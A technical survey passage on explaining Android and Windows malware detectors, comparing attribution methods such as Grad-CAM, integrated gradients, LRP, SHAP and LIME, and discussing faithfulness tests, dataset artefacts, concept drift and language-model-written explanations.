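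The master's thesis *Interpretable Machine Learning for malware characterization and identification* (Giovagnini, 2023) shows how such tracing can work. Giovagnini decompiled each app, replaced every opcode with a character and stored the characters in the order of the code. A separate legend file recorded where each class began and ended, so every pixel could be traced to one opcode and one line of code. This solves the lookup problem, but the heatmap is still coarse. Giovagnini used InceptionV3, whose last feature maps measure 8 by 8 at its standard input size of 299 by 299 pixels. At that size, each position of the heatmap covers about 1,400 pixels.

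Giovagnini then gave ChatGPT the code of the highest-ranked classes, asked why the network might have chosen them, and found the answers shrewd and helpful. This supports the plausibility of the explanations but not their faithfulness, because a language model can find suspicious code in a class whether or not the network relied on it. The benign apps and the malware also came from two different collections, so the network may have learned artefacts of those collections.

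Grad-CAM also works on images of an app's behaviour. Mercaldo and Santone (2023), in *An Explainable Convolutional Neural Network for Dynamic Android Malware Detection*, made images from the system calls of more than 6,000 running apps. Their detector had a recall of 0.837 but a precision of only 0.715, so more than a quarter of its alarms were false. Heatmaps could be especially useful for such a detector if they helped analysts recognise false alarms, but they would have to be faithful when the detector is wrong as well as when it is right.

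### Images made of named features

*Contrastive Learning for Robust Android Malware Familial Classification* (Wu, Dou and colleagues, 2021) presents IFDroid, a system that builds images from a graph of which functions in an app call which others, rather than from raw bytes. IFDroid uses four formulas to measure how central each of 426 sensitive API calls is in this graph. A call that the app never makes gets four zeros. The 1,704 values, padded with 60 zeros, fill an image of 42 by 42 pixels, so each pixel outside the padding corresponds to a known call.

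Naming the calls doesn't make their arrangement in the image meaningful. If the values are laid out call by call, the pixel directly below another belongs to a call 10 or 11 places later in the list and comes from a different formula. The heatmap's resolution is also limited. A standard ResNet-18, on which IFDroid is based, would reduce an image of this size to maps of 2 by 2 positions, each covering about a quarter of the calls. Wu and colleagues adapted the network to the small image, and the usefulness of the heatmaps depends on how much resolution this preserved.

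Wu and colleagues explain the classifications with Grad-CAM++. For one sample of the DroidKungFu family, three red areas contained seven API calls, including getDeviceID, getLine1Number (which reads the phone number), getCellLocation, write and connect. They conclude that the malware collects private data, writes it to files and sends it over the network or saves it elsewhere. This fits the calls well, but the image given to the classifier records only how central each call is, not whether the phone number ever reached the file or the network connection, so the analyst has to infer that link.

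Wu and colleagues also found, as they had expected, that heatmaps were mostly similar within a family and different between families. This is weak evidence of faithfulness because apps in the same family share code and so produce similar images, and even a poor explanation method usually gives similar results for similar inputs.

They chose Grad-CAM++ after trying several techniques because they considered it more interpretable. ResNet-18 normally uses global average pooling. If their version kept it, Grad-CAM would already have matched HiResCAM, while Grad-CAM++ would have left out every feature map that counted against the family. The choice may have produced clearer but less faithful pictures.

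Kulkarni and Stamp trained a convolutional network on their 22 by 22 feature images to distinguish ten malware families. It reached 91% accuracy, compared with 93% for a random forest. They had ordered the features in the images by their importance in the forest, with the most important first, so a heatmap of the network should be brightest near the start of the image if both models relied on the same features. In the heatmap for one test app, they saw only a slight tendency for the more important features to stand out, and concluded that the two models use very different criteria.

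The heatmap that Kulkarni and Stamp call Grad-CAM may actually be a plain gradient, since they describe it as the gradient of the output neuron with respect to the input. This would explain how it can single out one dark red pixel, in row 1, column 12, when Grad-CAM usually highlights broader regions.

Whatever the method, the mismatch does not show that the heatmap is unfaithful. The heatmap covers one app while the ranking covers the whole dataset, and a feature that matters little overall can be decisive for a particular app. The heatmap and the ranking also come from different models, and faithful explanations of two models should differ if the models use different features to reach the same classification.

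For the same reasons, the mismatch is weak evidence for Kulkarni and Stamp's conclusion. Even two rankings for the same forest disagreed in their study. Only four of the ten most important features by the forest's own measure were among the top 20 when they ranked features by how much performance fell after shuffling each one's values. A more direct test would alter the highlighted features and rerun the convolutional network.

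### Evidence from Windows malware

Two recent studies examine heatmaps more systematically, but neither uses Android apps. In *Through the Static*, Brosolo, Vinod P. and Conti (2025) rebuilt six published convolutional networks and applied them to three collections of Windows malware. They averaged the heatmaps of all files in a family to find the areas typical of it. They then masked the areas the heatmaps showed as less important and trained a different kind of model, a vision transformer, on what remained. Its F1 score was 2% to 8% higher than the benchmark values, and HiResCAM masks worked better than Grad-CAM masks.

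This suggests that the highlighted areas contain much of the information needed to recognise a family. It is less clear whether the original networks relied on those areas, because the improvement occurred in another model. The outline of a mask may also reveal the family, since the mask comes from networks that had already learned to recognise families.

HiResCAM's advantage is also puzzling. The masks shown in the paper come from EfficientNetB0 and DenseNet121, which normally use global average pooling, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM should give the same heatmap at the last convolutional layer. The difference presumably comes from changes to the networks, the choice of layer or the processing of the heatmaps.

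Bhavikatti and Stamp found that the two methods gave almost identical results, with an average difference of 0.00000004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their network applies global average pooling immediately after the last maps, so the remaining differences are probably rounding errors. This explains the agreement better than the reason they give, which is that the maps are small (7 by 7), because the methods disagree on the much smaller map in the four-position example.

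Their main experiment compares eight ways of turning a file into an image. They took the first 50,176 bytes of 1,000 files from each of 17 malware families and trained the same type of network on each kind of image. Their faithfulness score is high if revealing the heatmap's brightest regions first raises the predicted probability quickly and hiding them first lowers it quickly. Stability is the rank correlation between the heatmaps before and after slight noise is added to the image.

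| Image | Accuracy | Faithfulness | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomness of the bytes, Hilbert curve | 0.688 | 0.121 | 0.818 |
| Byte-pair counts, polar layout | 0.609 | 0.229 | 0.687 |
| Byte-pair counts, square grid | 0.601 | 0.106 | 0.835 |
| Raw bytes in grey | 0.592 | 0.056 | 0.934 |
| Type of byte, row by row | 0.536 | 0.118 | 0.944 |
| Randomness and type combined, Hilbert curve | 0.532 | 0.095 | 0.889 |
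| Bytes ordered by importance, spiral | 0.489 | 0.081 | 0.547 |
| Type of byte, Hilbert curve | 0.433 | 0.053 | 0.917 |

In Bhavikatti and Stamp's results, the kinds of image with more faithful heatmaps also tend to have higher accuracy. The rank correlation between the two is 0.79, and the polar images, which lead on faithfulness, have the second-highest accuracy. Bhavikatti and Stamp nevertheless conclude that accuracy and faithfulness do not coincide, because they say the images with the most faithful heatmaps have only middling accuracy. They also describe the stability ranking as nearly the reverse of the faithfulness ranking, but that correlation is only -0.33. Eight kinds of image are too few for either correlation to support a general rule. The table does show that the choice of image can change the faithfulness score about fourfold, even with the same explanation method and type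 of network. Plain grey images of raw bytes, the simplest and most common kind, score second lowest on faithfulness.

The study also trained classifiers on features taken from the heatmaps and the image texture beneath them. The best reached 29% accuracy, compared with 6% for guessing, and Bhavikatti and Stamp infer that the heatmaps contain information about the malware family. However, they computed each heatmap for the file's true family, so the classifiers' input depended on the label they were supposed to predict. An analyst who didn't know a file's family could not produce the same heatmap.

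The most faithful heatmaps in the table, those for the polar images, are also among the hardest to use. Each pixel in a polar image records how often one byte value follows another in the part of the file that the image covers. A bright region in the heatmap shows which byte pairs matter to the network, but not where they occur in the file. An analyst would have to search for every occurrence, and common pairs may occur thousands of times.

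## What attributions have shown about Android malware detectors

When a detector flags an Android app, the features with the highest attributions often match what analysts already know about the malware. Warnecke and colleagues found that explanations for Drebin+, the neural network that uses Drebin's features, consistently gave high values in malicious apps to SEND_SMS, READ_PHONE_STATE and getSimCountryIso, a call that returns the SIM card's country code. These features fit malware families such as FakeInstaller.

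They also examined DAMD, their rebuilt version of the opcode detector of McLaughlin and colleagues. Apps in this dataset have up to 520,000 inputs, but LRP and integrated gradients gave most of them values near zero, which left few enough for the team to inspect by hand. In every sample of the GoldDream trojan, the same opcode sequence stood out. It is in the onReceive method, which intercepts incoming messages and calls and stores their details in files before the malware sends them to a server. In the DroidKungFu and DroidDream families, the highlighted code contained exploits or installed the malware permanently.

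Two poor attribution methods would be unlikely to pick out the malicious method by chance from so much code, so this is good evidence that the network responds to something there. It is weaker evidence that the network recognises spying. Malware authors often insert the same code into many ordinary apps, and that code may be all that the samples of a family have in common. A network that learned to recognise the family by any shared stretch of code would also lead an analyst to onReceive. The team examined three well-documented families, so we can't tell from the result how often the highlighted code in other malware is unrelated to the attack.

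### Why benign verdicts are harder to explain

Explanations of benign verdicts revealed the artefact in Drebin+ (touchscreen support, LAUNCHER and INTERNET). Such verdicts are difficult to explain even when a detector has learned nothing odd, because an app is benign if it lacks malicious behaviour, such as sending premium messages, and there is no particular behaviour for the explanation to identify.

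The example detector gives a score of -0.3 to an app with LAUNCHER but neither SEND_SMS nor READ_PHONE_STATE. It classifies the app as benign because both permissions are absent. Even without LAUNCHER, the score would be 0, still well below the threshold of 0.5. But integrated gradients with the empty vector as baseline gives (0, 0, -0.3), which makes LAUNCHER appear to be the only reason for the verdict, because absent features can't receive any attribution from this baseline.

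Using a malicious app as the baseline gives a better answer. On the line from (1,1,1) to (0,0,1), the neuron is off for the first half and active for the second, so each permission has an average slope of 0.5. Each permission's value falls from 1 to 0, so its attribution is -0.5. The attributions are (-0.5, -0.5, 0). They correctly trace the benign verdict to the missing permissions, but they omit the artefact because LAUNCHER is present at both ends of the line.

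This leaves two explanations for the result on Drebin+. The network may treat the three features as strong evidence that an app is benign, or they may top the list because nearly every app has them and the features that matter most are absent. Warnecke and colleagues observed that setting benign features to zero usually doesn't change a prediction, which gives some support to the second explanation. Both can be true, as in the example detector, where LAUNCHER lowers the score but doesn't determine the classification. Deleting the three features from benign apps and measuring how far the score rises would show how much they matter.

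The same imbalance causes a different problem for black-box methods such as LIME, which deletes random features from copies of an app and fits a simple linear model to the detector's outputs on them. LIME needs some of these copies to receive the opposite verdict, but deleting features often turns a malicious verdict benign and rarely does the reverse. For Drebin+, only 31% of benign apps had at least 5% of their copies receive the opposite verdict, so most benign apps had no meaningful explanation. Gradient-based methods always return numbers, though for a benign app these may describe little more than what ordinary apps have in common.

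### Detectors that recognise an app's age

A feature that looks like evidence of malicious behaviour can be an artefact of the dataset. Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2022) showed this with the dates of apps in *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection*. They identified six earlier studies that had reported excellent results using old malware and newer benign apps. This mismatch is common because researchers rarely update malware collections after releasing them, while Google Play always has recent benign apps.

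The team took 33,000 malicious and 132,000 benign apps from AndroZoo, a large public archive. The apps dated from 2010 to 2020, and the team trained detectors on selections from different years. A linear detector with Drebin's features reached 92.4% accuracy when both classes covered the whole period, 99.3% with malware from 2010 to 2012 and benign apps from 2018 to 2020, and 99.1% with those periods swapped.

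To find out why, Liu and colleagues multiplied each feature's weight by its value in the app. For a linear detector, this is the same as gradient times input. They averaged these attributions over the test apps of each class. The table shows which class each feature counted towards and its average attribution in that class.

| Feature | Change in Android | New malware, old benign apps | Old malware, new benign apps |
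|---|---|---|---|
| AdActivity, a component of Google's advertising service | Added in 2013 | Malware, 0.59 | Benign, 0.92 |
| READ_EXTERNAL_STORAGE | Added in 2012 | Malware, 1.13 | Benign, 0.54 |
| getDeviceId | Deprecated in 2017 | Benign, 0.05 | Malware, 0.44 |
| HttpPost | Deprecated in 2015 | Benign, 0.10 | Malware, 0.38 |

The attribution for getDeviceId changes with the age of the apps that contain it, even though what the call does stays the same. The call reads the phone's identifier, so an analyst who saw it near the top of an explanation would probably take it as a sign of spying. The last column seems to confirm this, but with the dates swapped, the call counts slightly towards a benign verdict. A plausible explanation like the one for Drebin+ therefore doesn't rule out an artefact, although the Drebin collection at least covers only a few years.

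Liu and colleagues also counted how often an app's ten highest attributions included features that Android had added or removed during the period, with deprecated features counted as removed. When the malware was new, 93% of malicious apps had an added feature in the top ten, compared with 10% of benign ones. When the benign apps were new, the figures were 18% and 90%. The counts for removed features are less convincing, because these features appeared in the top ten of 84% of the old malware but also of 83% of malware in the selection with matching dates. Outdated features in the top ten are therefore not enough to conclude that a detector has learned the age of apps.

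The strongest evidence came from a test that doesn't depend on attributions. The team took the detector trained on old malware and new benign apps and tested it on new malware and old benign apps. Its accuracy fell to 14%. When they swapped the training and test sets, accuracy fell to 10%. If unfamiliar apps had merely confused the detectors, accuracy would have been near 50%, the same as guessing. It was far lower because the detectors had mostly learned to separate old apps from new ones, a rule that gives the wrong answer when the ages are reversed.

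The attributions helped identify which features carried information about age. Liu and colleagues also tried two explanation methods that don't use gradients. One was the attention weights of XMal, a neural network that learns how strongly to weight each feature. The other was LIME, applied to a neural network, a random forest and a support vector machine. With old malware and new benign apps, all of these detectors reached at least 98% accuracy, and an added feature was among the highest-ranked for 77% to 83% of benign apps but no more than about 2% of malware. Agreement between such different methods makes it less likely that the pattern comes from a fault in one of them.

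### Detectors that recognise where an app came from

The app store is another source of artefacts. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) reports that about 80% of the apps in AndroZoo come from Google Play, but about 70% of those that at least ten virus scanners flag come from Chinese markets. A researcher who ignores this will mostly combine benign apps from one store with malware from others.

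The team behind the paper trained linear support vector machines on 10,000 benign apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from two Chinese markets. They then replaced the malware with 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. With Drebin's features, the share of malware that the detector caught fell from 96% to 85%, although accuracy only fell from 99.4% to 98.0%. The address play.google.com was among the five features that pointed most strongly to the benign class. The paper concludes that the detector had learned to distinguish the origins of apps. This is a ranking for the whole model rather than an attribution for one app, but in a linear detector both come from the same weights. (The paper uses LRP only for a different task, finding vulnerabilities in source code.)

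The web address can't account for the whole drop. A second detector, which used opcode sequences and so never received any addresses, declined even more: the share of malware it caught fell from 88% to 73%. Its opcodes may contain other traces of the store, such as common software libraries. But malware that gets into Google Play may also be harder to recognise, in which case detection would fall even if the detector had learned no artefact. Removing play.google.com from the input and retraining the first detector would help separate these possibilities.

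Soi, Sanna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Enhancing android malware detection explainability through function call graph APIs* that explanations are often unhelpful because the features have little to do with what an app does. They therefore restrict their detector's input to calls to critical Android functions, which they find by following the app's code from its entry points. They explain the detector with SHAP and report accuracy comparable to that of existing detectors on more than 40,000 apps.

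Restricting the input removes artefacts such as store addresses and gives analysts a shorter list of meaningful names. But it also makes almost any explanation look plausible, because every remaining feature describes something the app can do. Function calls can reveal an app's age too, as the getDeviceId example shows. An analyst might find play.google.com a strange reason for a verdict but accept getDeviceId without question.

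### Artefacts nobody was looking for

Researchers found these artefacts when they already suspected a problem. Liu and colleagues could check features against the dates in Android's documentation, and the team that found the play.google.com artefact was investigating the influence of app stores. An analyst who inspects a new detector usually doesn't know which artefacts to suspect.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help in this situation. They trained networks on images, not apps, so the evidence is indirect. The networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays, detected knee arthritis or identified dog breeds. For some networks, they added a signal, such as a small hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, to the training images of one class. They counted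 a network as relying on the signal if adding it to other images changed the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

The attribution methods usually highlighted the tag when a network relied on it, but they also highlighted it when a network did not. The table compares the attributions with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A value of 1 means the two are identical.

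| Task | Gradient, network relies on tag | Gradient, normal network | Integrated gradients, network relies on tag | Integrated gradients, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee arthritis | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

For dog breeds, the map barely indicates whether the network relies on the tag, and the plain gradient matches the ideal map slightly better for the normal network. This seriously undermines treating a highlighted artefact as proof that the model uses it. None of the methods handled the blurred background reliably.

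The evidence on unknown artefacts is more mixed than the paper's conclusion suggests. Adebayo and colleagues compared the explanations that the two kinds of network gave for images without a tag. Nobody could have detected the problem from these explanations if they had been nearly identical, but for gradients and integrated gradients the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is weak on the team's own scale. However, an engineer normally has just one network and no clean copy to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different measure for the same problem and argues that some explanations may be effective at revealing unknown artefacts. A person may still not be able to see a difference that a program can measure.

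Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a model before. When a classifier relied on an artefact and participants had not been warned about artefacts, the median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The explanation made people somewhat more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. The median rating with SmoothGrad was still 3 when participants were told about possible artefacts.

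Android features are easier to interpret than pixels because they have names. An analyst who sees play.google.com at the top of a list can recognise it as odd without having suspected it beforehand. Artefacts spread over many ordinary features are harder to spot, like the blurred background. Liu and colleagues found that some features outside their list of added ones also became important only when the benign apps were recent. A list of ten harmless-looking feature names may not reveal such a pattern. Adebayo and colleagues advise testing for a suspected artefact with inputs that contain it, and computing attributions for the class it favours. For play.google.com, that means explaining benign verdicts on apps that contain the address.

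### Explanations as apps change

Newer studies follow the effect of time more closely. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015, and represented them with Drebin's features. One of its detectors, a neural network trained on apps from 2013 and 2014, reached an F1 score of 97% on test apps from those years. Its score fell to an average of 57% on apps from 2016 and 2017 and 48% on apps from 2018 to 2025. The network missed 2.5% of the malware from 2013 and 2014 and 64% of the malware from 2018 to 2025, while false alarms became rarer. Researchers call such changes in the data over time "concept drift".

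Attributions could help explain the decline, but they can be ambiguous. A linear detector's weights stay fixed after training, so its attributions change over the years only because newer apps contain different features. A feature that loses importance may have disappeared from malware or become so common that it no longer separates the classes. To tell which, an analyst has to count how often the feature occurs in each class.

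Most of the recent Android work on this question uses SHAP rather than gradients. Haque and colleagues use it to track shifts in feature importance, and *Diagnosing and Mitigating Domain Shift in Permission-Based Android Malware Detection* uses it for permissions. *McNdroid* (2026) groups related features and averages their absolute SHAP values. In its graph-derived data, signals from Android's TelephonyManager and WebView lost importance as the time gap grew, while general graph statistics gained importance. Web domains, permissions and restricted API calls remained the leading static features, although their shares varied.

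The shift is interesting because graph statistics give an analyst less to check than a named telephone function. But an average of absolute values measures only how strongly a group moved the score, not whether the direction was right, so the graph statistics could have kept the detector working or caused its errors. Separate averages for the malware it caught and the malware it missed would help show which.

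Other methods explain the change itself, and *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) describes several. Dream, for example, uses concepts of app behaviour to detect and explain drift in Android classifiers. Another study, on Windows malware, applies integrated gradients to a drift score, which measures how unusual a file is compared with known families. These attributions explain why a file looks new, not why a detector classifies it as malicious, so analysts shouldn't substitute one explanation for the other.

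### Do explanations help analysts?

Finding an artefact mainly helps the person who builds a detector. There is little evidence that attributions help an analyst decide about a single app. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, reviewed more than 300 papers on explainable machine learning in security and classified 75 of them. Most (58%) aimed to help the users of a model make decisions, but only 14% of cases included user studies. Li and Gadyatskaya likewise knew of no systematic user study of explainable malware detection.

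Li and Gadyatskaya cite two studies from other fields. In one, an experiment on managing diabetes, explanations persuaded people to follow advice even when it was wrong, and did not improve their performance. In the other, practitioners knew that explanation methods disagree but often relied on their favourite. If malware analysts behave similarly, a convincing explanation could make them less likely to notice a false alarm. Nobody yet knows how often this happens. Finding out would require experiments that include wrong verdicts and compare analysts' decisions with and without explanations.

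### Written explanations from language models

People without technical training find lists of features hard to read, so some systems produce text instead. XMal matches the features with the highest attention weights to descriptions of malicious behaviour. According to Li and Gadyatskaya, its developers compared the resulting text with known descriptions of malware families. This comparison tests whether the text is plausible, but not whether it is faithful to how the model classifies apps.

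Recent systems use large language models. *TraceRAG* (2025) uses them to explain Android malware and its behaviour, and *Enhancing Android Malware Detection with Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) combines code analysis with plain-language descriptions, partly to communicate better with analysts. *MARD* (2026) distinguishes systems in which a language model classifies the app from those in which it prepares the input for another detector. AppPoet, which is in the second group, uses a language model to summarise an app's permissions, function calls and web addresses, then gives the summaries to a neural network that classifies the app.

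This arrangement limits what a gradient-based attribution can explain. Researchers could trace AppPoet's score back through the neural network to the words of a summary, but the language model wrote those words. If the summary described a harmless permission as suspicious, a faithful attribution would highlight the description without showing that it was wrong. An analyst would have to compare the summary with the app to find the error.

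When a language model gives both the verdict and the reasons, the reasons may not reflect how it reached the verdict at all. In *MARS*, a study of Windows and Linux malware, Choi (2026) stresses that a plausible rationale is not evidence of faithfulness and cites earlier work in which written explanations omitted factors that had influenced the answer. For one part of the study, Choi obtained the justifications by asking three models about the same files again, so those texts could not be a record of how the models had reached their original verdicts.

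MARS instead uses the language model only to make claims about a file, and a fixed formula turns them into a score. Each claim has a category and a severity from 1 to 5. For example, a claim that the file may install itself permanently has a weight of 2.0. At the highest severity, the formula multiplies this weight by 1.5, so the claim adds 3 points. The score is the sum of the points from all claims, so an analyst can see exactly how much each one added, as with the weights in Drebin.

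But only the last step is transparent. The formula does not use the wording of a claim, which is the part an analyst reads, and nobody can see why the model made the claim or assigned its severity. No experts checked whether the claims were correct, and Choi did not measure whether they helped analysts. The approach was also less accurate than asking the model directly for a verdict. On 1,195 files, the gap was 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points across all six language models tested.

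*AsmRAG* (Karbab, 2026) detects Windows malware and supports its explanations with code that an analyst can examine. It splits a program into functions and compares each with functions from known programs. It flags the program as malicious if a large enough share of its functions resemble malicious ones. It then selects the flagged function closest to known code from the most likely family, and a language model writes an explanation that compares the two. Karbab reports an F1 score of 96.5% on a collection of about 40,000 programs.

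The matching code is useful evidence because an analyst can check it without trusting the written explanation. But the explanation covers only one function, while the verdict depends on the share of functions the system flagged. If the system flagged 30 of a program's 100 functions, removing the explained function would leave 29 of 99, and the share would barely change. The explanation can therefore give a good reason to consider the program malicious without giving the reason for the system's verdict.

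## How faithfulness is measured and how the methods score

Researchers can check whether an explanation gives the reason for a verdict by changing the features it lists and running the detector again. Warnecke and colleagues applied such checks to two Android detectors, and integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) scored best. The significance of that result depends on how the checks work.

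### Removing features, keeping them and predicting changes

The deletion test removes the features ranked highest by an attribution and measures how far the score falls. Let x be the app, f the detector's score and S the k features with the highest attributions. The test computes

f(x without S), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

and plots the results as a curve. If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. For a single value of k, researchers call the drop comprehensiveness:

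comprehensiveness = f(x) - f(x without S)

The converse test keeps the top features and removes everything else. It measures whether they are enough to produce the score:

sufficiency = f(x) - f(x with only S)

Here a low value is better, because it means that the score survives.

Both tests use only the ranking. Infidelity also uses the sizes of the attributions. It treats them as a prediction of how the score will respond to a change I in the features, and averages the squared error over many such changes:

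infidelity = average of (φ·I - [f(x) - f(x - I)])²

The vector φ contains the attributions. If the changes consist of removing 0-or-1 features, φ·I is just the sum of the removed features' attributions.

Agreement between two methods is the share of top k features that their lists, S1 and S2, have in common, |S1 ∩ S2| / k. Calculating it doesn't involve the detector.

The example detector shows how differently these measures can behave. The app with all three features has a score of 0.7.

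| Features named as most important | Score after removing them | Score with only them |
|---|---|---|
| SEND_SMS | 0.7 | 1 |
| SEND_SMS and READ_PHONE_STATE | -0.3 | 1 |
| LAUNCHER | 1 | -0.3 |

An explanation that names only SEND_SMS fails the deletion test, because READ_PHONE_STATE keeps the score up, but it passes the converse test.

The deletion test also gives the same result for two attributions that differ greatly in quality. Integrated gradients gives this app (0.5, 0.5, -0.3), while gradient times input gives (0, 0, -0.3) and misses both permissions. But both rank the permissions above LAUNCHER, so they produce the same curve, with values of 0.7, 0.7, -0.3 and 0 after zero, one, two and three removals. Infidelity gives them different scores, but which one scores better depends on the changes tested.

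| Changes tested | Infidelity of integrated gradients | Infidelity of gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature at a time | 0.167 | 0 |
| Removing every possible combination | 0.143 | 0.286 |

If the test removes only one feature at a time, as leave-one-out does, the explanation that ignores both permissions gets a perfect score. It scores worse when the test also removes both permissions together.

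### Six methods on four security systems

Warnecke and colleagues compared three gradient-based methods with three black-box ones (LIME, SHAP and LEMNA). The gradient-based methods were the plain gradient, integrated gradients with 64 steps, and LRP with the epsilon rule (ε = 0.001). LEMNA was designed for security and fits a mixture of linear models to the detector's outputs on altered inputs.

Two of the four systems, Drebin+ and DAMD, detect Android malware. Drebin+ is the network that uses Drebin's features, trained on three quarters of 129,013 apps. DAMD is the opcode network, trained and tested on only 2,123 apps. The other two are Mimicus+, which detects malicious PDF files from 135 features, and VulDeePecker, which finds vulnerabilities in C and C++ source code.

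The team removed features differently depending on the kind of input. For Drebin+ and Mimicus+, they set the features to 0. For DAMD, they replaced each opcode with the no-op instruction, which does nothing, and for VulDeePecker, they replaced each piece of code with a vector of zeros. They then measured the output for the class the model had originally predicted. The table gives the area under the resulting curves, where lower is better.

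| Method | Drebin+ (Android) | DAMD (Android) | Mimicus+ (PDF) | VulDeePecker (source code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.446 | 0.499 | 0.206 | 0.574 |
| LRP | 0.474 | 0.504 | 0.213 | 0.625 |
| Plain gradient | 0.472 | 0.858 | 0.213 | 0.856 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.919 | 0.257 | 0.571 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.983 | 0.405 | 0.764 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.966 | 0.565 | 0.869 |

Integrated gradients has the lowest area on both Android systems and the lowest average (0.431, against 0.454 for LRP), although LIME is marginally better on source code. The paper concludes that gradient-based methods beat black-box ones on every criterion. That claim is too strong for this test, because LIME's average of 0.582 is slightly better than the plain gradient's 0.600.

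Integrated gradients was invented to fix saturation, and LRP's epsilon rule does not fix it, yet integrated gradients scores only 0.028 better than LRP on Drebin+. Saturation may seldom affect how features rank in this network. The deletion test may also miss the difference between the two methods, as it does for the example detector.

### Why the plain gradient keeps up on one Android system and fails on the other

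On Drebin+ and Mimicus+, the plain gradient scores almost exactly the same as LRP. Both systems use 0-or-1 features, so the plain gradient equals gradient times input for every feature an app contains. LRP's epsilon rule also gives the same result as gradient times input in ReLU networks, as Ancona and colleagues proved. The plain gradient could still have put features that the app lacks at the top of its list, where removing them would have no effect. The similar scores suggest that this rarely happened, perhaps because the team ranked only features that were present.

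DAMD is different because its network first converts each opcode into an embedding vector, whose entries can be any number. The plain gradient measures how the output would respond to a small shift in this vector, without taking the vector's values into account. LRP does take them into account and reached 0.504 on the same network, so the gradients probably contained the necessary information but needed multiplying by the input. VulDeePecker also uses embeddings, and the plain gradient does badly there too.

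Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics*, say that saturation causes small gradients on important features. But saturation in a ReLU network would have affected LRP on DAMD as well, so the missing multiplication by the input is the likelier cause. This multiplication can change which features rank highest. In the same paper's results on PDF malware, the plain gradient and gradient times input shared only one of their top ten features, while gradient times input and integrated gradients shared eight.

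### Short lists, repeated runs and waiting times

An analyst can't inspect hundreds of thousands of opcodes, so Warnecke and colleagues also measured sparsity, the extent to which an explanation gives most features attributions near zero. They scaled each app's attributions to between -1 and 1 and computed the share of features with attributions within a distance r of zero. Sparsity is the area under the curve of this share as r grows from 0 to 1, so a value near 1 means that almost every feature has an attribution near zero. In one malicious app in the DAMD data, LRP gave 14 opcodes a scaled attribution above 0.2, compared with 2,048 for LEMNA.

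Repeatability is the agreement between the feature lists a method produces in three runs on the same inputs, using the top 10 features for Drebin+ and the top 50 for DAMD. The table shows these results and each method's average time per app on an ordinary processor.

| Method | Sparsity, Drebin+ and DAMD | Repeatability, Drebin+ and DAMD | Seconds, Drebin+ and DAMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.847 and 0.999 | 1 and 1 | 0.11 and 0.69 |
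| LRP | 0.846 and 0.964 | 1 and 1 | 0.008 and 0.013 |
| Plain gradient | 0.846 and 0.949 | 1 and 1 | 0.008 and 0.011 |
| LIME | 0.757 and 0.833 | 0.48 and 0.04 | 0.03 and 0.74 |
| SHAP | 0.783 and 0.713 | 0.26 and 0.007 | 9.1 and 4.5 |
| LEMNA | 0.681 and 0.625 | 0.42 and 0.016 | 4.6 and 690 |

The gradient-based methods give identical results on every run because they do the same calculation each time, while the black-box methods depend on random changes to the input. On DAMD, two runs of SHAP shared on average less than one of their top 50 opcodes. SHAP estimates Shapley values from a sample of altered inputs, and such unstable lists show that the sample was far too small for so many features. SHAP's poor deletion result therefore reflects this estimate, not Shapley values in general.

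The benchmark doesn't include a random ranking for comparison, but SHAP comes close to one on DAMD because it picks almost entirely different opcodes each time. Its area of 0.966 suggests that replacing arbitrary opcodes barely affects the network. By comparison, integrated gradients does substantially better at 0.499, and even the plain gradient's 0.858 is probably a little better than chance.

On DAMD, integrated gradients takes about 63 times as long as the plain gradient, as expected from its 64 steps. At an average of 0.3 seconds, it is still fast enough for an analyst, although the paper's summary puts the time at less than 50 milliseconds. LEMNA takes more than 11 minutes for an average DAMD app and about an hour for the largest. The times for the black-box methods exclude creating the altered inputs and running the detector on them, so LIME's apparent speed advantage over integrated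 gradients on Drebin+ may not be real.

Sparsity, repeatability and speed don't show that an explanation is faithful. The plain gradient has all three on DAMD but still picks out the wrong opcodes. A program that named the INTERNET permission as the main reason for every verdict would be perfectly repeatable without using the detector at all. It would fail a randomisation test, which checks whether attributions change when the network's weights do.

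### What a falling score can mean

Removing features creates inputs unlike those in the detector's training data. If we set SEND_SMS to 0 in a Drebin vector, the vector may still contain the sendTextMessage call that requires this permission. Few real apps have this combination, so the training data do little to determine how the detector scores it. The score may fall because SEND_SMS mattered or because the combination is unusual. An opcode sequence with no-ops scattered through it is probably just as unlike DAMD's training data.

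For images, *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that deletion scores vary greatly with the replacement value, and that the values that erase information most effectively also push images off-distribution fastest. Tests that start with an empty image and restore the top-ranked parts first have a related problem, because the empty image is itself off-distribution. They favour any method that makes the image resemble familiar inputs in few steps, whether or not its ranking is right. For Drebin, the equivalent starting point is an app with no features.

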